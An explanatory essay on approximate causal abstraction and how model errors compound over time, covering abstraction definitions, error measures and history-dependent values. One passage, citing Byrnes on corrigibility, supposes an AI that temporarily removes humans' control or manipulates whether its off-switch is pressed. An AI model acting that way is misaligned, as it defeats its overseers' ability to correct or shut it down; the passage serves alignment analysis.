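# How errors in approximate causal abstractions grow over long time horizons

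## Causal models at two levels, and what happens when they are run through time

A causal abstraction is a simple causal model that stands in for a more detailed one. It should give the same answers as the detailed model about what would happen if part of the system were changed. For example, an engineer can predict the effect of heating a gas from its temperature and pressure, without modeling the molecules. In practice, the two models agree only roughly. That is often good enough for predicting the next moment, but it may be useless for predicting the distant future, because a model that predicts many steps ahead bases each prediction on its earlier ones, including their errors. Those errors can add up, multiply or die away.

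Two groups of researchers have answered parts of this question. Since about 2017, philosophers and computer scientists have worked out what it means for one causal model to abstract another, exactly or approximately. Since the early 2000s, researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by interacting with an environment, have studied how reliable a program's plans are when it makes them with an imperfect model. The two groups usually use different terms, so the basic ideas of both need some introduction.

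### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. The exogenous variables represent outside influences that the model does not explain. Every other variable is endogenous and has an equation that computes its value from other variables. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Three separate coin flips decide whether the first bulb is on, whether the second is on, and whether daylight comes in. The room is bright if at least one of these sources gives light. Given the results of the coin flips, the equations determine everything else. A full setting of the exogenous variables is called a context, and a probability distribution over contexts makes the model probabilistic.

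An intervention overrides an equation. To model the removal of the first bulb, for example, we replace that bulb's equation with "off", leave the other equations unchanged and solve again. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Anyone who finds the room dark can infer that both bulbs are off, but we can infer nothing about the bulbs from forcing the brightness variable to "dark", because their equations are unchanged and the coins still determine their states.

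### Two routes to one answer

A litre of gas holds roughly 10²² molecules, so nobody models it molecule by molecule. A high-level model describes the gas by its temperature and pressure, while a low-level model describes its molecules. An abstraction map, τ, sends each low-level state to the high-level state that describes it. Many low-level states usually map to the same high-level state, so a high-level state is also called a macro-state, meaning a group of low-level states that the modeller treats as one. A companion map, ω, translates low-level interventions into high-level ones.

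With these two maps there are two ways to find out what an intervention does to the high-level variables. One can intervene in the low-level model, let its equations run, and abstract the result with τ. Or one can abstract first, by translating the intervention with ω, and then run the high-level model. The abstraction is exact if both routes always end in the same place. For a low-level model L, a high-level model H, an intervention i and a context u with high-level counterpart u′, the condition reads

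τ(L(u, i)) = H(u′, ω(i)).

In a probabilistic model, the two sides are probability distributions over high-level states, and the abstraction is exact if these distributions are identical for every intervention considered.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election with 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign can run. The low-level model has a variable for each vote. The high-level model has the vote totals of three blocs of 33 voters and a variable for who won. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, and the high-level probabilities can match the low-level ones exactly, but only because the modeller allows interventions on the advertisements alone. If somebody forces voter 3 to vote in favour, the total of that voter's bloc may still be anything from 1 to 33. No high-level intervention on the total matches this,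 because fixing the total would rule out values that are still possible, and leaving it free would allow a total of 0, which is now impossible. A claim that an abstraction is exact therefore applies only to a specified set of interventions.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the general definition, which they called exact transformation. Beckers and Halpern found it too permissive because a convenient choice of probabilities, or of ω, can hide differences between two models that most people would consider significant. In their stricter version, called τ-abstraction, τ alone determines how interventions translate, and the two routes must agree in every context, not just in distribution.

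Researchers can easily choose high-level variables for which no exact abstraction exists. Physicians once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradiction to adding together LDL and HDL, two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on the heart. A diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL can increase the total by the same amount but affect patients differently, so an equation that takes only the total as input cannot give both results.

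### Why exactness is rare

A climate model of the equatorial Pacific shows the same difficulty in a milder and more typical form. The model comes from *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka and colleagues, 2016), and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses it as a working example. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid. Wind affects sea temperature, and unmeasured outside causes may affect both. The high-level model replaces the whole wind map with one variable, C, and the whole temperature map with another, E. Each variable has far fewer possible values than the map it replaces. Chalupka and colleagues learned from data which maps to group under each value. One value of E turned out to correspond to El Niño, which climate scientists conventionally define by the average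 temperature deviation in a rectangular region of the ocean.

There are two ways to compute E from a wind map and a context. In the first, the low-level equations give a temperature map, and τ assigns that map to a value e. In the second, the high-level equation computes a value e′ from the value of C to which the wind map belongs. The abstraction is exact only if e equals e′ for every wind map and every context. Many wind maps share each value of C. If two of them, in the same context, lead to temperature maps in different groups, the high-level equation must be wrong about at least one of them. The model of Chalupka and colleagues was not exact, though its predictions were close enough to be informative. Beckers and colleagues maintain that high-level models in science are in general only approximate abstractions.

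Part of the reason is that an exact abstraction must hold even under low-level interventions that nobody would ever carry out. Setting a room to 70°F normally means turning on a heater, but superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the same average, and an exact abstraction would have to cover that case too. Idealisation is another source of mismatch. Beckers and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as the result of two steps. The first assumes that molecules collide without friction, which is false but close to true, and the second replaces their kinetic energy with temperature. Even the second kind of step, replacing low-level quantities with a high-level one, can fail in a textbook case. In a forum review, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, John Wentworth offered a fluid as an abstraction of a cloud of colliding particles, then reported in the comments that the example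 does not satisfy the definition of a τ-abstraction.

Fitting the high-level equations to data can introduce a different kind of error. Even when the grouping is sound, the numbers in the equations may be wrong because they were fitted to too few observations or the wrong ones. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) states more generally that exact abstractions are rare in reality and that any abstraction learned from data is approximate. Exactness is also all-or-nothing, so it does not distinguish a model that narrowly fails from one that fails completely. That distinction requires a measure of how large the failure is, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have not settled on one.

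### Giving each moment its own variables

Beckers and colleagues leave feedback and delay out of their climate example, but both matter once the model runs for more than one step. Wind changes the temperature of the sea, which in turn changes the wind. With one variable for each, the arrows form a loop. But the standard definitions assume an acyclic model, in which one can list the variables so that each depends only on those before it.

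The usual way to remove such a loop is to unroll the process, giving every time step its own copy of the variables. Wind on Monday then affects the sea on Tuesday, which affects the wind on Wednesday. This works because if each variable refers to a definite instant, its causes all lie at earlier instants, as Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018) state in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*. A model with two variables and a hundred steps becomes an acyclic model with two hundred variables. Interventions need no new definition, which Boeken and Mooij (2024) confirm in *Dynamic Structural Causal Models* for a wider class of models that includes continuous time. Setting Wednesday's wind overrides the equation for that day's wind but leaves Thursday's equation in force.

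A plan is then a series of interventions at successive times. *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (Pearl and Robins, 2013) gives a medical example in which a patient receives two doses of a drug at different times and the outcome is survival. An unconditional plan fixes both doses in advance, while a conditional plan sets the second dose according to what the physician observes between the two, such as a bout of pneumonia.

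Dropping the time index after the analysis and writing simply "X affects Y" can lead to errors, as Janzing and colleagues show. In their model, X at each step is α times its previous value plus noise, and Y is β times the previous X plus γ times the previous Y plus noise. If we repeatedly record X and Y at the same moment and fit a line through the points, its slope is αβ/(1 − αγ). If we instead hold X permanently at a fixed value, Y settles at β/(1 − γ) times that value. With α and γ at 0.5 and β at 1, the slope is about 0.67 and the true effect is 2. They differ because the observation concerns a single moment while the intervention covers all of them. An exact abstraction of this process exists, but its high-level X must be a weighted sum of past values of X. A high-level model of a process must therefore account for time as well as the grouping of states.

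An unrolled model makes predictions by computing the state at step 1, using that state to compute step 2, and continuing up to the last step of interest, the horizon T. The resulting trajectory is called a rollout. *Dynamic Structural Causal Models for Delay Prediction* (2026) describes a model of delay in a computer network that works this way. A user fixes a variable such as packet length, and the program computes all the other variables in causal order at each step before moving on to the next. If one step of a high-level model is exact from every low-level state, then T steps are also exact, because each step starts from the correct macro-state. But the definition of exactness can't be used to work out how large the error will be by step T when one step is slightly off.

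### Markov chains, policies, discounting and total variation distance

A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The state therefore has to contain everything about the past that bears on the future, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses. A Markov chain is also a causal model in the sense above, because each state has an equation that computes it from the previous state and fresh noise. A Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, adds a numerical reward at each step and actions that change the probabilities.

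A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each available action, so it corresponds to Pearl and Robins's conditional plan. Under a fixed policy, the decision process reduces to a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are the original ones averaged over the actions the policy would pick.

Discounting gives later rewards less weight. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. (This γ is unrelated to the γ of Janzing and colleagues.) At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 per cent of its original weight, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, recall an equivalent interpretation, in which rewards keep their full value but the process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. At γ = 0.99, such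 a process lasts 100 steps on average. Discounting therefore acts as a soft horizon, and choosing γ also sets how far ahead the model must be accurate.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose one forecast gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The distance is 0.1 because the forecasts differ by 0.1 on the probability of rain and by no more than that on any other event. Lobel and Parr work with the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome, here 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. Overlap and total variation distance always sum to 1. Many papers, including theirs, state model error as an L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. The L1 distance is exactly twice the total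 variation distance, so comparing bounds from different papers may require adjusting for a factor of two.

### A machine with a hidden load

We can follow an error through time using the example of a machine that is either working or stopped. At the start of each step, a fair coin flip makes its load light or heavy, regardless of earlier loads. Under heavy load the machine switches between working and stopped, in either direction, with probability 0.02, and under light load it never switches. The true probability of a switch in any one step is therefore ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0 = 0.01.

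The high-level model's abstraction map τ keeps only the machine's condition, dropping the load. The allowed interventions set that condition, as a repair does. Because the load starts afresh at every step, the condition by itself is a Markov chain, and a high-level model using this map with a switching probability of 0.01 would be an exact abstraction. But the people who fitted the model had records only from periods of heavy load, so they set the probability to 0.02.

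When the machine starts in "working", the low-level model gives a probability of 0.99 that it is still working after one step, once τ has removed the load. The high-level model gives 0.98. The total variation distance between the two predictions is 0.01, and by symmetry it is the same when the machine starts in "stopped". The one-step error, ε, is the largest such distance over all states and actions, so here ε = 0.01.

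Anyone who plans with this model for T steps makes the 0.01 error at every step, and each step after the first starts from a prediction that is already slightly wrong. How does the total error grow with T? And is it larger when the planner cares about the whole course of events, such as how many steps the machine spent working or whether it ever stopped, than when the planner cares only whether the machine is working at the end?

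## Stating the value and checking that the abstraction can express it

Whether a model is accurate enough depends on what the planner wants. A planner who needs the machine to be running on the last day of the month can ignore a stoppage in the second week, but one who has promised a customer uninterrupted service cannot. The planner therefore has to state the value first, then check that the high-level model keeps enough information to compute it.

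### Kinds of value

We can write most values as a function V that assigns a number to each trajectory. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) defines the objective of a learning program this way. A plan's worth is then the average of V over the trajectories it might produce, weighted by their probabilities.

Let s(t) be the state at step t, and let 1[...] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The table applies five formulas to a machine that starts out working and then, over six steps, is working, stopped, stopped, working, working and stopped.

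| Kind of value | Formula | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state value | g(s(T)) | 1 if the machine is working at the horizon | 0 |
| Running total | r(s(1)) + ... + r(s(T)) | Earn 5 for each step working, lose 2 for each step stopped | 9 |
| Count | Sum over t of 1[s(t−1) in A and s(t) in B] | Number of changes from working to stopped | 2 |
| Ever or never | Maximum over t of 1[s(t) in E] | 1 if the machine ever stopped | 1 |
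| Order of events | 1[s(i) in A and s(j) in B for some i < j] | 1 if the machine worked again after a stop | 1 |

These kinds overlap. A count is a running total of ones and zeros, and an event has happened at some point exactly when its count is at least one. But order can change while every total stays the same. For example, a machine that is stopped for two steps and then works for two has the same total working time as one that works for two steps and then stops for two, but only the first machine has recovered.

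Computer scientists often express "ever" and "never" in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences. "Finally p" is true of a trajectory if p holds at some step, and "globally p" is true if p holds at every step. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a discounted version, in which "globally p" has the value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. With λ = 0.99, a machine that should never stop scores about 0.39 if it first stops at step 50 and 0.87 if it first stops at step 200. Without the discount, and with no horizon, an action that never stops the machine is worth 1, while an action with a tiny chance of stopping it at each step is worth 0.

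A value on the causal route of events requires more than one trajectory. Suppose the machine is stopped at step 9 and a technician sets it to "working" at step 10. It might have restarted at step 10 anyway, and the record of what happened looks the same in both cases. To find out whether the repair made the difference, we have to run the model twice in the same context u:

V = 1[working at step 10 in L(u, repair) and stopped at step 10 in L(u, no repair)].

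A τ-abstraction preserves this comparison because it holds in every context, but an exact transformation, which matches only probabilities, need not.

### Why the course of events can matter

Philosophers have discussed history-dependent value mostly in connection with human lives. In *Well-Being and Time*, J. David Velleman denies that the value of a life is the sum of how well the person fares at each moment. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins in bliss and slides into misery. He thinks most people would judge the improving life better, even if every moment of one life has an equally good counterpart in the other. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) calls this the shape of a life hypothesis and finds it plausible.

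A defender of simple addition can reply that people who prefer the improving life are assuming that joys and miseries are more intense in adulthood, which would make the sums unequal. Velleman doubts this, because people would probably mention the trend itself when explaining their preference. He adds that if well-being were additive, the early chapters of a biography would already limit how well or badly the life could turn out, and readers do not think of biographies that way.

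Velleman thinks that timing matters only because of how events relate to each other. Giving later years more weight would not capture this view, since the result would still be a running total. After years of struggle, a politician might win an election, or win the lottery and retire. Both could improve his moment-to-moment well-being equally, but the election would reward his struggle, while the lottery would make it unnecessary.

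A small calculation can show whether a value is a running total. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, derive the condition under which preferences over histories reduce to a sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the latest step. Without discounting, putting the same step in front of any history must change its value by the same amount. For good and bad decades, this means that

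V(bad, good) − V(good) = V(bad, bad) − V(bad).

For anyone who places extra value on recovering from a bad decade, the left side is larger, so no undiscounted running total can represent that person's view.

The same issue has come up in AI safety, where Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* discusses how to build a corrigible AI, meaning one that does not resist being shut down or having its goals changed. Byrnes suspects that no AI concerned purely with future states can be corrigible. "The humans will remain in control" is a condition on the whole period, and an AI that cared only about humans being in control at the end could take their power away now and return it much later. A commenter objected that a ranking of trajectories still leaves out causation. People want pressing the off-switch to cause the shutdown, and a value that only requires the two to coincide gives the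 AI a reason to manipulate whether anyone presses the switch.

Researchers in reinforcement learning came to the subject by asking which tasks a reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks given as a ranking of whole trajectories or as a set of acceptable policies. It proves that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, cannot express some tasks of each type. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others, because the reward for going north from a given square cannot depend on whether the robot was already going north.

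### The test for expressibility

Applying τ to every state in a low-level trajectory gives a high-level trajectory. The abstraction can express a value only if low-level trajectories that map to the same high-level trajectory always have the same value. If this condition holds, we can assign that shared value to the high-level trajectory and no longer need the low-level one. If even one pair of low-level trajectories that could occur has the same high-level trajectory but different values, no function of the high-level trajectory can give the correct value for both.

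The number of stoppages passes the test for the machine with a hidden load, because two trajectories with the same sequence of conditions have the same number of stoppages even if their loads differ.

Now suppose the owner cares about wear, measured as the number of steps the machine works under heavy load. One machine works three steps under light load, and another works three under heavy load. Their high-level trajectories are identical, but their wear is 0 and 3, so the abstraction cannot express this value.

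This failure differs from an error that grows as the model runs, because wear is already ambiguous after one step, when it could be 0 or 1. Correcting the switching probability would make the high-level model exact, but the trajectory would still not determine the wear. By contrast, the high-level model can express the number of stoppages but predicts it wrongly because of the error in the switching probability, which better data would fix.

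An abstraction can also lose information by skipping time steps. Suppose the high-level model records the machine's condition only at every tenth step. A machine that stops at step 3 and restarts at step 7 has the same record as one that never stopped. The question "did it ever stop?" therefore fails the test, though "is it working at step 100?" still passes.

A grouping of states can make good causal sense and still merge outcomes that differ greatly in value. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) examines the method that Chalupka and colleagues used to find the El Niño variable. The method merges outcomes that are equally probable under every intervention. In an invented example about smoking, death before 50 and death after 90 each have a probability of 0.026 for Marlboro smokers, 0.024 for smokers of other brands and 0.001 for non-smokers. The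 method therefore puts them in one category, although the person choosing whether to smoke values them very differently. Kinney and Watson propose merging two outcomes only if they have equal utility whatever the cause.

The test applies to individual trajectories, so it is stricter than necessary for a planner who cares only about the average. In the smoking example, early and late death are equally likely within the merged category, so giving the category the mean of their utilities would produce the correct average. Similarly, the machine's owner could count each working step as half a unit of wear, because a fair coin decides the load. These shortcuts work only while the mixture inside each macro-state stays the same. A medical treatment that prevented early deaths would make the first average wrong, and an operator who saved heavy loads for certain days could make the second wrong.

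An insurance example in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how much the mixture can matter. A data scientist merges two cheap plans into the single value "cheap", although the insurer has a 90 per cent chance of approving a claim under one plan and a 10 per cent chance under the other. One company mostly sells the better plan and another mostly sells the worse one, so the approval rate among holders of cheap plans is 74 per cent at the first company and 26 per cent at the second. Xia and Bareinboim treat an intervention on "cheap" as a random choice among the plans it covers. This makes the question well defined, but the answer still depends on the probabilities of that choice.

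### Moving history into the state

A value that depends on history can often become an end-state value if the state includes a memory variable. For "did the machine ever stop?", the variable is a flag that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 at the first stop:

m(t) = max(m(t−1), 1[stopped at step t]).

The value is then m(T), which we can read from the final state. A count needs a counter that goes up by one at each event, and a running total needs a variable that holds the sum so far. To show whether the machine recovered after a stop, a variable only has to record which of three stages the machine has reached: not yet stopped, stopped but not yet recovered, or recovered.

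The flag turns the machine's two states into three: working and never stopped, working after a stop, and stopped. The flag follows from conditions that the high-level model already predicts, so the model needs no new data and its one-step error remains 0.01. But the flag never resets, which affects how errors build up over many steps.

Reward machines are a systematic way to add such memory. A reward machine, as defined in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), has a finite set of memory states. At each step it takes in the latest events, such as "picked up coffee", updates its memory state and gives a reward. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The memory starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot gets the coffee. Reaching the office in u₁ earns a reward of 1, while stepping on a decoration in either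 state ends the task with no reward.

The reward for entering the office depends on history if the state is only the robot's location, but not if the state includes both its location and the memory state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example that reward machines can express but Markov rewards cannot. In this example, an agent alternates between two states, and the preferred policies are those that take a different action in each.

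In principle, the method works for any value defined on histories. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the value of the history up to and including that step minus the value of the history before it. These rewards add up to the value of the whole history, though computing them may require remembering everything that has happened so far.

Whether a value is an end-state value or a trajectory value therefore depends on what the state includes. Total running time is normally a trajectory value, but it becomes an end-state value if the machine has an hour meter. If the grid robot's state included its previous move, a Markov reward could favour repeating it. In later comments on *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, one reader pointed out that an "outcome" could include the total happiness received over all time steps. Byrnes counts caring about both the year 3000 and the year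 4000 as a preference about future states, because both dates lie far beyond the course of action. With the horizon at 4000, the same preference is a trajectory value unless the state in 4000 contains a record of the year 3000. So a claim that end-state values are safer than trajectory values means little without a list of the variables in the state. A memory variable in a model is accurate by definition, but a physical record can be wrong or tampered with.

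### Limits of adding memory

A memory variable can only record what the high-level model represents. A wear counter is updated from the load at each step, so adding one to the machine's high-level model helps only if τ also preserves the load or the counter itself.

Adding memory also makes the abstraction larger. Over 100 steps, a counter of working steps needs 101 values, while a complete record of the machine's condition at each step has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. Without a fixed horizon, a reward machine cannot even count working steps, because its memory is finite and the count has no upper limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the number of visits to a state as an example of something reward machines cannot express.

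*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) removes this restriction by adding counters. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a stack, a list in which only the top item is accessible. In one of its tasks, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return along the same path. The stack stores each move on the way in, and the agent reverses the moves one by one on the way out. After n moves in four possible directions, there may be up to 4ⁿ paths to remember, which is about a trillion for n = 20. But the agent can choose its next move from the top item alone, so acting well may take much less memory than recording the history.

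Discounting can create a similar difficulty. Alur and colleagues show that the best policy may require infinite memory if different parts of a temporal-logic formula have different discount factors, whereas finite memory is enough if all the factors are the same.

No memory variable can settle whether a repair made the difference, because that takes a second run of the model without the repair.

Some values are hard even to state formally. A critic asked Byrnes to express "the humans remain in control" as a function in a toy environment, and Byrnes replied that neither he nor anyone else knew how. We cannot run the full test on a value like that, but we can still look for failures. If people clearly judge two courses of events differently and the abstraction maps both to the same high-level trajectory, the abstraction has lost something they care about.

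## Measuring abstraction error in a form that adds up

A planner whose value passes the test for expressibility still needs to know how wrong the high-level model is. A good measure of that error gives an upper bound on the error in the planner's value. It also guarantees that when someone simplifies a model twice, the total error is at most the sum of the two separate errors. Some widely used measures don't provide this second guarantee.

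### The τ-α definition

Beckers and colleagues start with a metric, which gives the distance between any two high-level states. Only identical states are at distance zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and going through a third state is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). The researcher chooses the metric. If a state records gender and height, a researcher who cares only about height can give gender a weight of zero.

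To compare a low-level model L with a high-level model H, we choose an intervention i and a context u, find the resulting high-level state by both routes, and measure the distance between the two results. We repeat this for every allowed intervention and every context and keep the largest distance. The answer also depends on which high-level context u′ we match with each low-level context u. Beckers and colleagues regard this matching as a minor matter, so they use whichever one gives the smallest answer:

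d(L, H) = min over matchings of the max over i and u of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(u′, ω(i))).

H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L if d(L, H) is at most α. For example, if the metric is in degrees and α is 2, the high-level prediction is off by at most 2 degrees for every allowed intervention in every context. If α is 0, H is an exact τ-abstraction.

Older measures compare causal graphs, whose arrows show which variables directly affect others. One counts the arrows that differ. Another counts the pairs of variables for which the two graphs give different distributions for the second variable after an intervention on the first. Beckers and colleagues object that this second count does not measure how far apart the distributions are. For the machine with a hidden load, a model with a switching probability of 0.5 is far worse than the model with 0.02 but would get the same count.

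Their own definition can also miss errors. It gives α = 0 for the machine, even though the high-level model has the wrong switching probability. A low-level context determines the steps at which the machine switches. Any pattern of switches can occur in either model, so we can match each low-level context with a high-level context that has the same pattern, and the two routes always agree. The high-level model is wrong only about how probable each pattern is, and this version of the definition ignores probabilities.

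### Expected distance, large misses and implementations

For probabilistic models, Beckers and colleagues replace the largest distance over contexts with the average, weighting each context by its probability. They still take the largest distance over interventions. The matching must now also turn the low-level probabilities into the high-level ones.

For one step of the machine, we set the distance to 0 if the two routes give the same condition and 1 otherwise. The best matching pairs every low-level switch with a high-level switch. The high-level model then has an extra switch with probability 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, so α = 0.01, the same as the one-step error ε. With a 0-or-1 metric, the smallest possible average distance is the total variation distance, as long as the contexts are detailed enough to allow the best matching.

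Two models can have the same expected distance but very different risks of a large error. Suppose one model of a 100-step process always gets one step wrong, while another gets every step right in 99% of runs and every step wrong in the rest. Both have an expected distance of 1 step. For people mainly concerned about serious mistakes, Beckers and colleagues offer a second measure, the probability that the distance is at least β. With β = 50, it is 0 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. Knowing only the expected distance α is enough to bound this probability, which is at most α/β, here 0.02.

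Both measures use the worst low-level intervention, however strange. But we often know roughly how an intervention will be carried out. A heater with a fan, for example, spreads heat fairly evenly through a room. We can represent this knowledge with an intervention distribution, which gives, for each high-level intervention, the probability of every low-level intervention that could carry it out. In the third version of the definition, we average the distance over contexts and over these low-level interventions, and take the worst case only over high-level interventions.

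*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) applies the same idea to total cholesterol. If physicians change total cholesterol only through diets that have similar effects on LDL and HDL, the abstraction error is lower than if they may use any diet.

### What α limits in an unrolled model

In an unrolled model, a high-level state is a whole trajectory, so the metric has to compare trajectories. There are many ways to do that.

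Suppose that in the worst case, the low-level route gives a machine that is stopped from step 40 to step 59 and works for the rest of the 100 steps, while the high-level route gives a machine that works throughout. The table shows α under four distances.

| Distance between two trajectories | α | What a small α limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the conditions at step 100 differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | The end state only |
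| Number of steps at which the conditions differ | 20 | The end state and running totals |
| Share of steps at which the conditions differ | 0.2 | Averages over time |
| 1 if the conditions differ at any step, otherwise 0 | 1 | Every value with a limited range |

The first distance is zero for many pairs of different trajectories, so it is not a metric. With this distance, α = 0 means only that the high-level model always gets the last step right, not that the abstraction is exact.

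If one unit of distance can change a value by at most c, the error in that value is at most cα. The running total adds 5 for each working step and subtracts 2 for each stopped one, so each step that differs changes the total by 7. With the second distance, the error is therefore at most 7 × 20 = 140, which is exactly the error here. With the third distance, α is only 0.2, but one unit stands for all 100 steps, so c is 700 and the limit is again 140. The first distance gives no limit on the error in the total.

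The question "did the machine ever stop?" is harder because a single wrong step can change the answer. If the expected number of wrong steps is 0.05, the model's answer is wrong with probability at most 0.05, but if the expected number is 3, α gives no useful limit. A planner who has added an "ever stopped" flag to the state can include it in the first distance, and α then covers this question too.

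### Worst case or average

Suppose a model allows 100 interventions and has an error of 0.001 for 99 of them and 0.5 for the last. If all are equally likely, the average error is about 0.006. This average greatly understates the error for someone who chooses the last intervention, and a planner that searches for the most promising plan may tend to select the interventions that the model gets wrong.

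The worst case protects against this, but considering too many interventions can make the abstraction less accurate on the ones that matter. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) looked for the best way to relate a simple model of lung cancer to a detailed one, so that the two agreed on the probability of cancer under three settings of a person's environment. When they minimised the largest error over every intervention that affects the outcome, the models' probabilities differed by 0.22 to 0.28. When they considered only interventions on direct causes, the differences were 0.12 to 0.18. The larger set gave worse results because the abstraction also had to fit interventions that did not matter for the question.

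A sensible error measure takes the worst case over the planner's choices and the average over whatever is random. The version with an intervention distribution does this if the way a high-level intervention is carried out is random. If the planner can also choose the implementation, the worst case should cover that choice too.

### A measure without a metric

Rischel and Weichwald raise two objections to choosing a metric. First, a metric on high-level states requires researchers to decide how important each newly invented high-level variable is while they are still judging whether those variables are any good. Second, choosing a metric well requires detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and anyone who has that knowledge could judge the model directly by the actions it would lead them to take, without asking how closely it resembles a more detailed one.

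They propose comparing probability distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If we flip a fair coin and draw an outcome from the first distribution on heads and from the second on tails, the divergence is the amount of information the outcome gives about which side the coin landed on. The outcome gives no information if the distributions are identical, and it fully determines the side if they never produce the same outcome. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence.

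Rischel and Weichwald measure an abstraction's error by comparing two distributions for each high-level intervention. The first is the distribution of results from drawing a low-level implementation from the intervention distribution, running the low-level model and abstracting the outcome. The second is the high-level model's prediction. The error is the largest distance between the two over all high-level interventions. Both distributions are joint over all high-level variables, so in an unrolled model the comparison covers the whole trajectory.

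This also suggests an experiment for testing a model against reality. One player secretly flips a coin to decide whether to carry out an intervention in the real world or simulate it with the model. The other player sees the result and states the probability that it is real. With suitable scoring, the best possible average score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model and reality.

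The main argument for a metric is that some mistakes are worse than others. If the true temperature is certain to be 20 degrees, predictions of 21 and 90 are equally wrong by the Jensen-Shannon distance, because neither overlaps with the truth. A model that predicts every stoppage one step late may be good enough for a planner who cares about total running time, but it could count as completely wrong when whole trajectories are compared. The objection about purpose is much weaker once the planner has stated a value, because the value shows which differences matter. Judging a model by its recommended actions requires a new test for each task, while one α can cover many plans.

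Total variation distance is a useful compromise because it needs no metric but still limits the error in the expected value of any quantity with a known range. If a quantity lies between 0 and 700 and the distance is 0.01, its expected value is wrong by at most 7. Total variation distance is also never more than about 1.41 times the Jensen-Shannon distance, when the latter is computed with natural logarithms, so a planner can use the Jensen-Shannon distance to set an upper limit on total variation. The two numbers may still be quite different, as they are for the machine's one-step error, which is 0.01 in total variation and about 0.029 in Jensen-Shannon distance.

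### Two small errors that make a large one

Rischel and Weichwald use a model of a room with two air conditioners to show why the choice of measure matters. The temperature and each air conditioner's setting are numbers from 1 to 100. If both air conditioners are set to 100, the probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n². If only the first is set to 100, the probability is proportional to 1/n³. If the first has any other setting, the probability is proportional to 1/100ⁿ, which makes a temperature of 1 almost certain.

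A modeller simplifies this in two steps, averaging over the second air conditioner's settings to remove its influence, then doing the same for the first. The table compares the predictions when someone sets both to 100.

| Measure | First step | Second step | Sum | Both steps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
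| Total variation distance | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The first two rows are the results of Rischel and Weichwald, and the third follows from their formulas. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is a common measure of how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p. It is the sum of p(n) × ln(p(n)/q(n)) over all outcomes n. Both steps look harmless by this measure, but their combined divergence is more than twice the sum. The full model gives a 39 per cent chance of a temperature above 1, while the final model gives about 1.2 per cent. (The paper prints 0.01 per cent, which does not match its formulas.)

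This happens because KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability in the reference model, and the reference model changes between the steps. The second step divides the probabilities of temperatures of 4 and above by about 100. This change seems to matter little in the intermediate model, where these temperatures have a total probability of only 3.5 per cent, but it matters much more in the full model, where they have a probability of 17 per cent. Rischel and Weichwald prove that two steps can each have a KL divergence as small as we like while their combined divergence is as large as we like.

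The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids this problem, and by their composition theorem, the error of two successive abstractions is at most the sum of the separate errors. The proof relies on the triangle inequality and the fact that applying the same map to two distributions cannot move them further apart.

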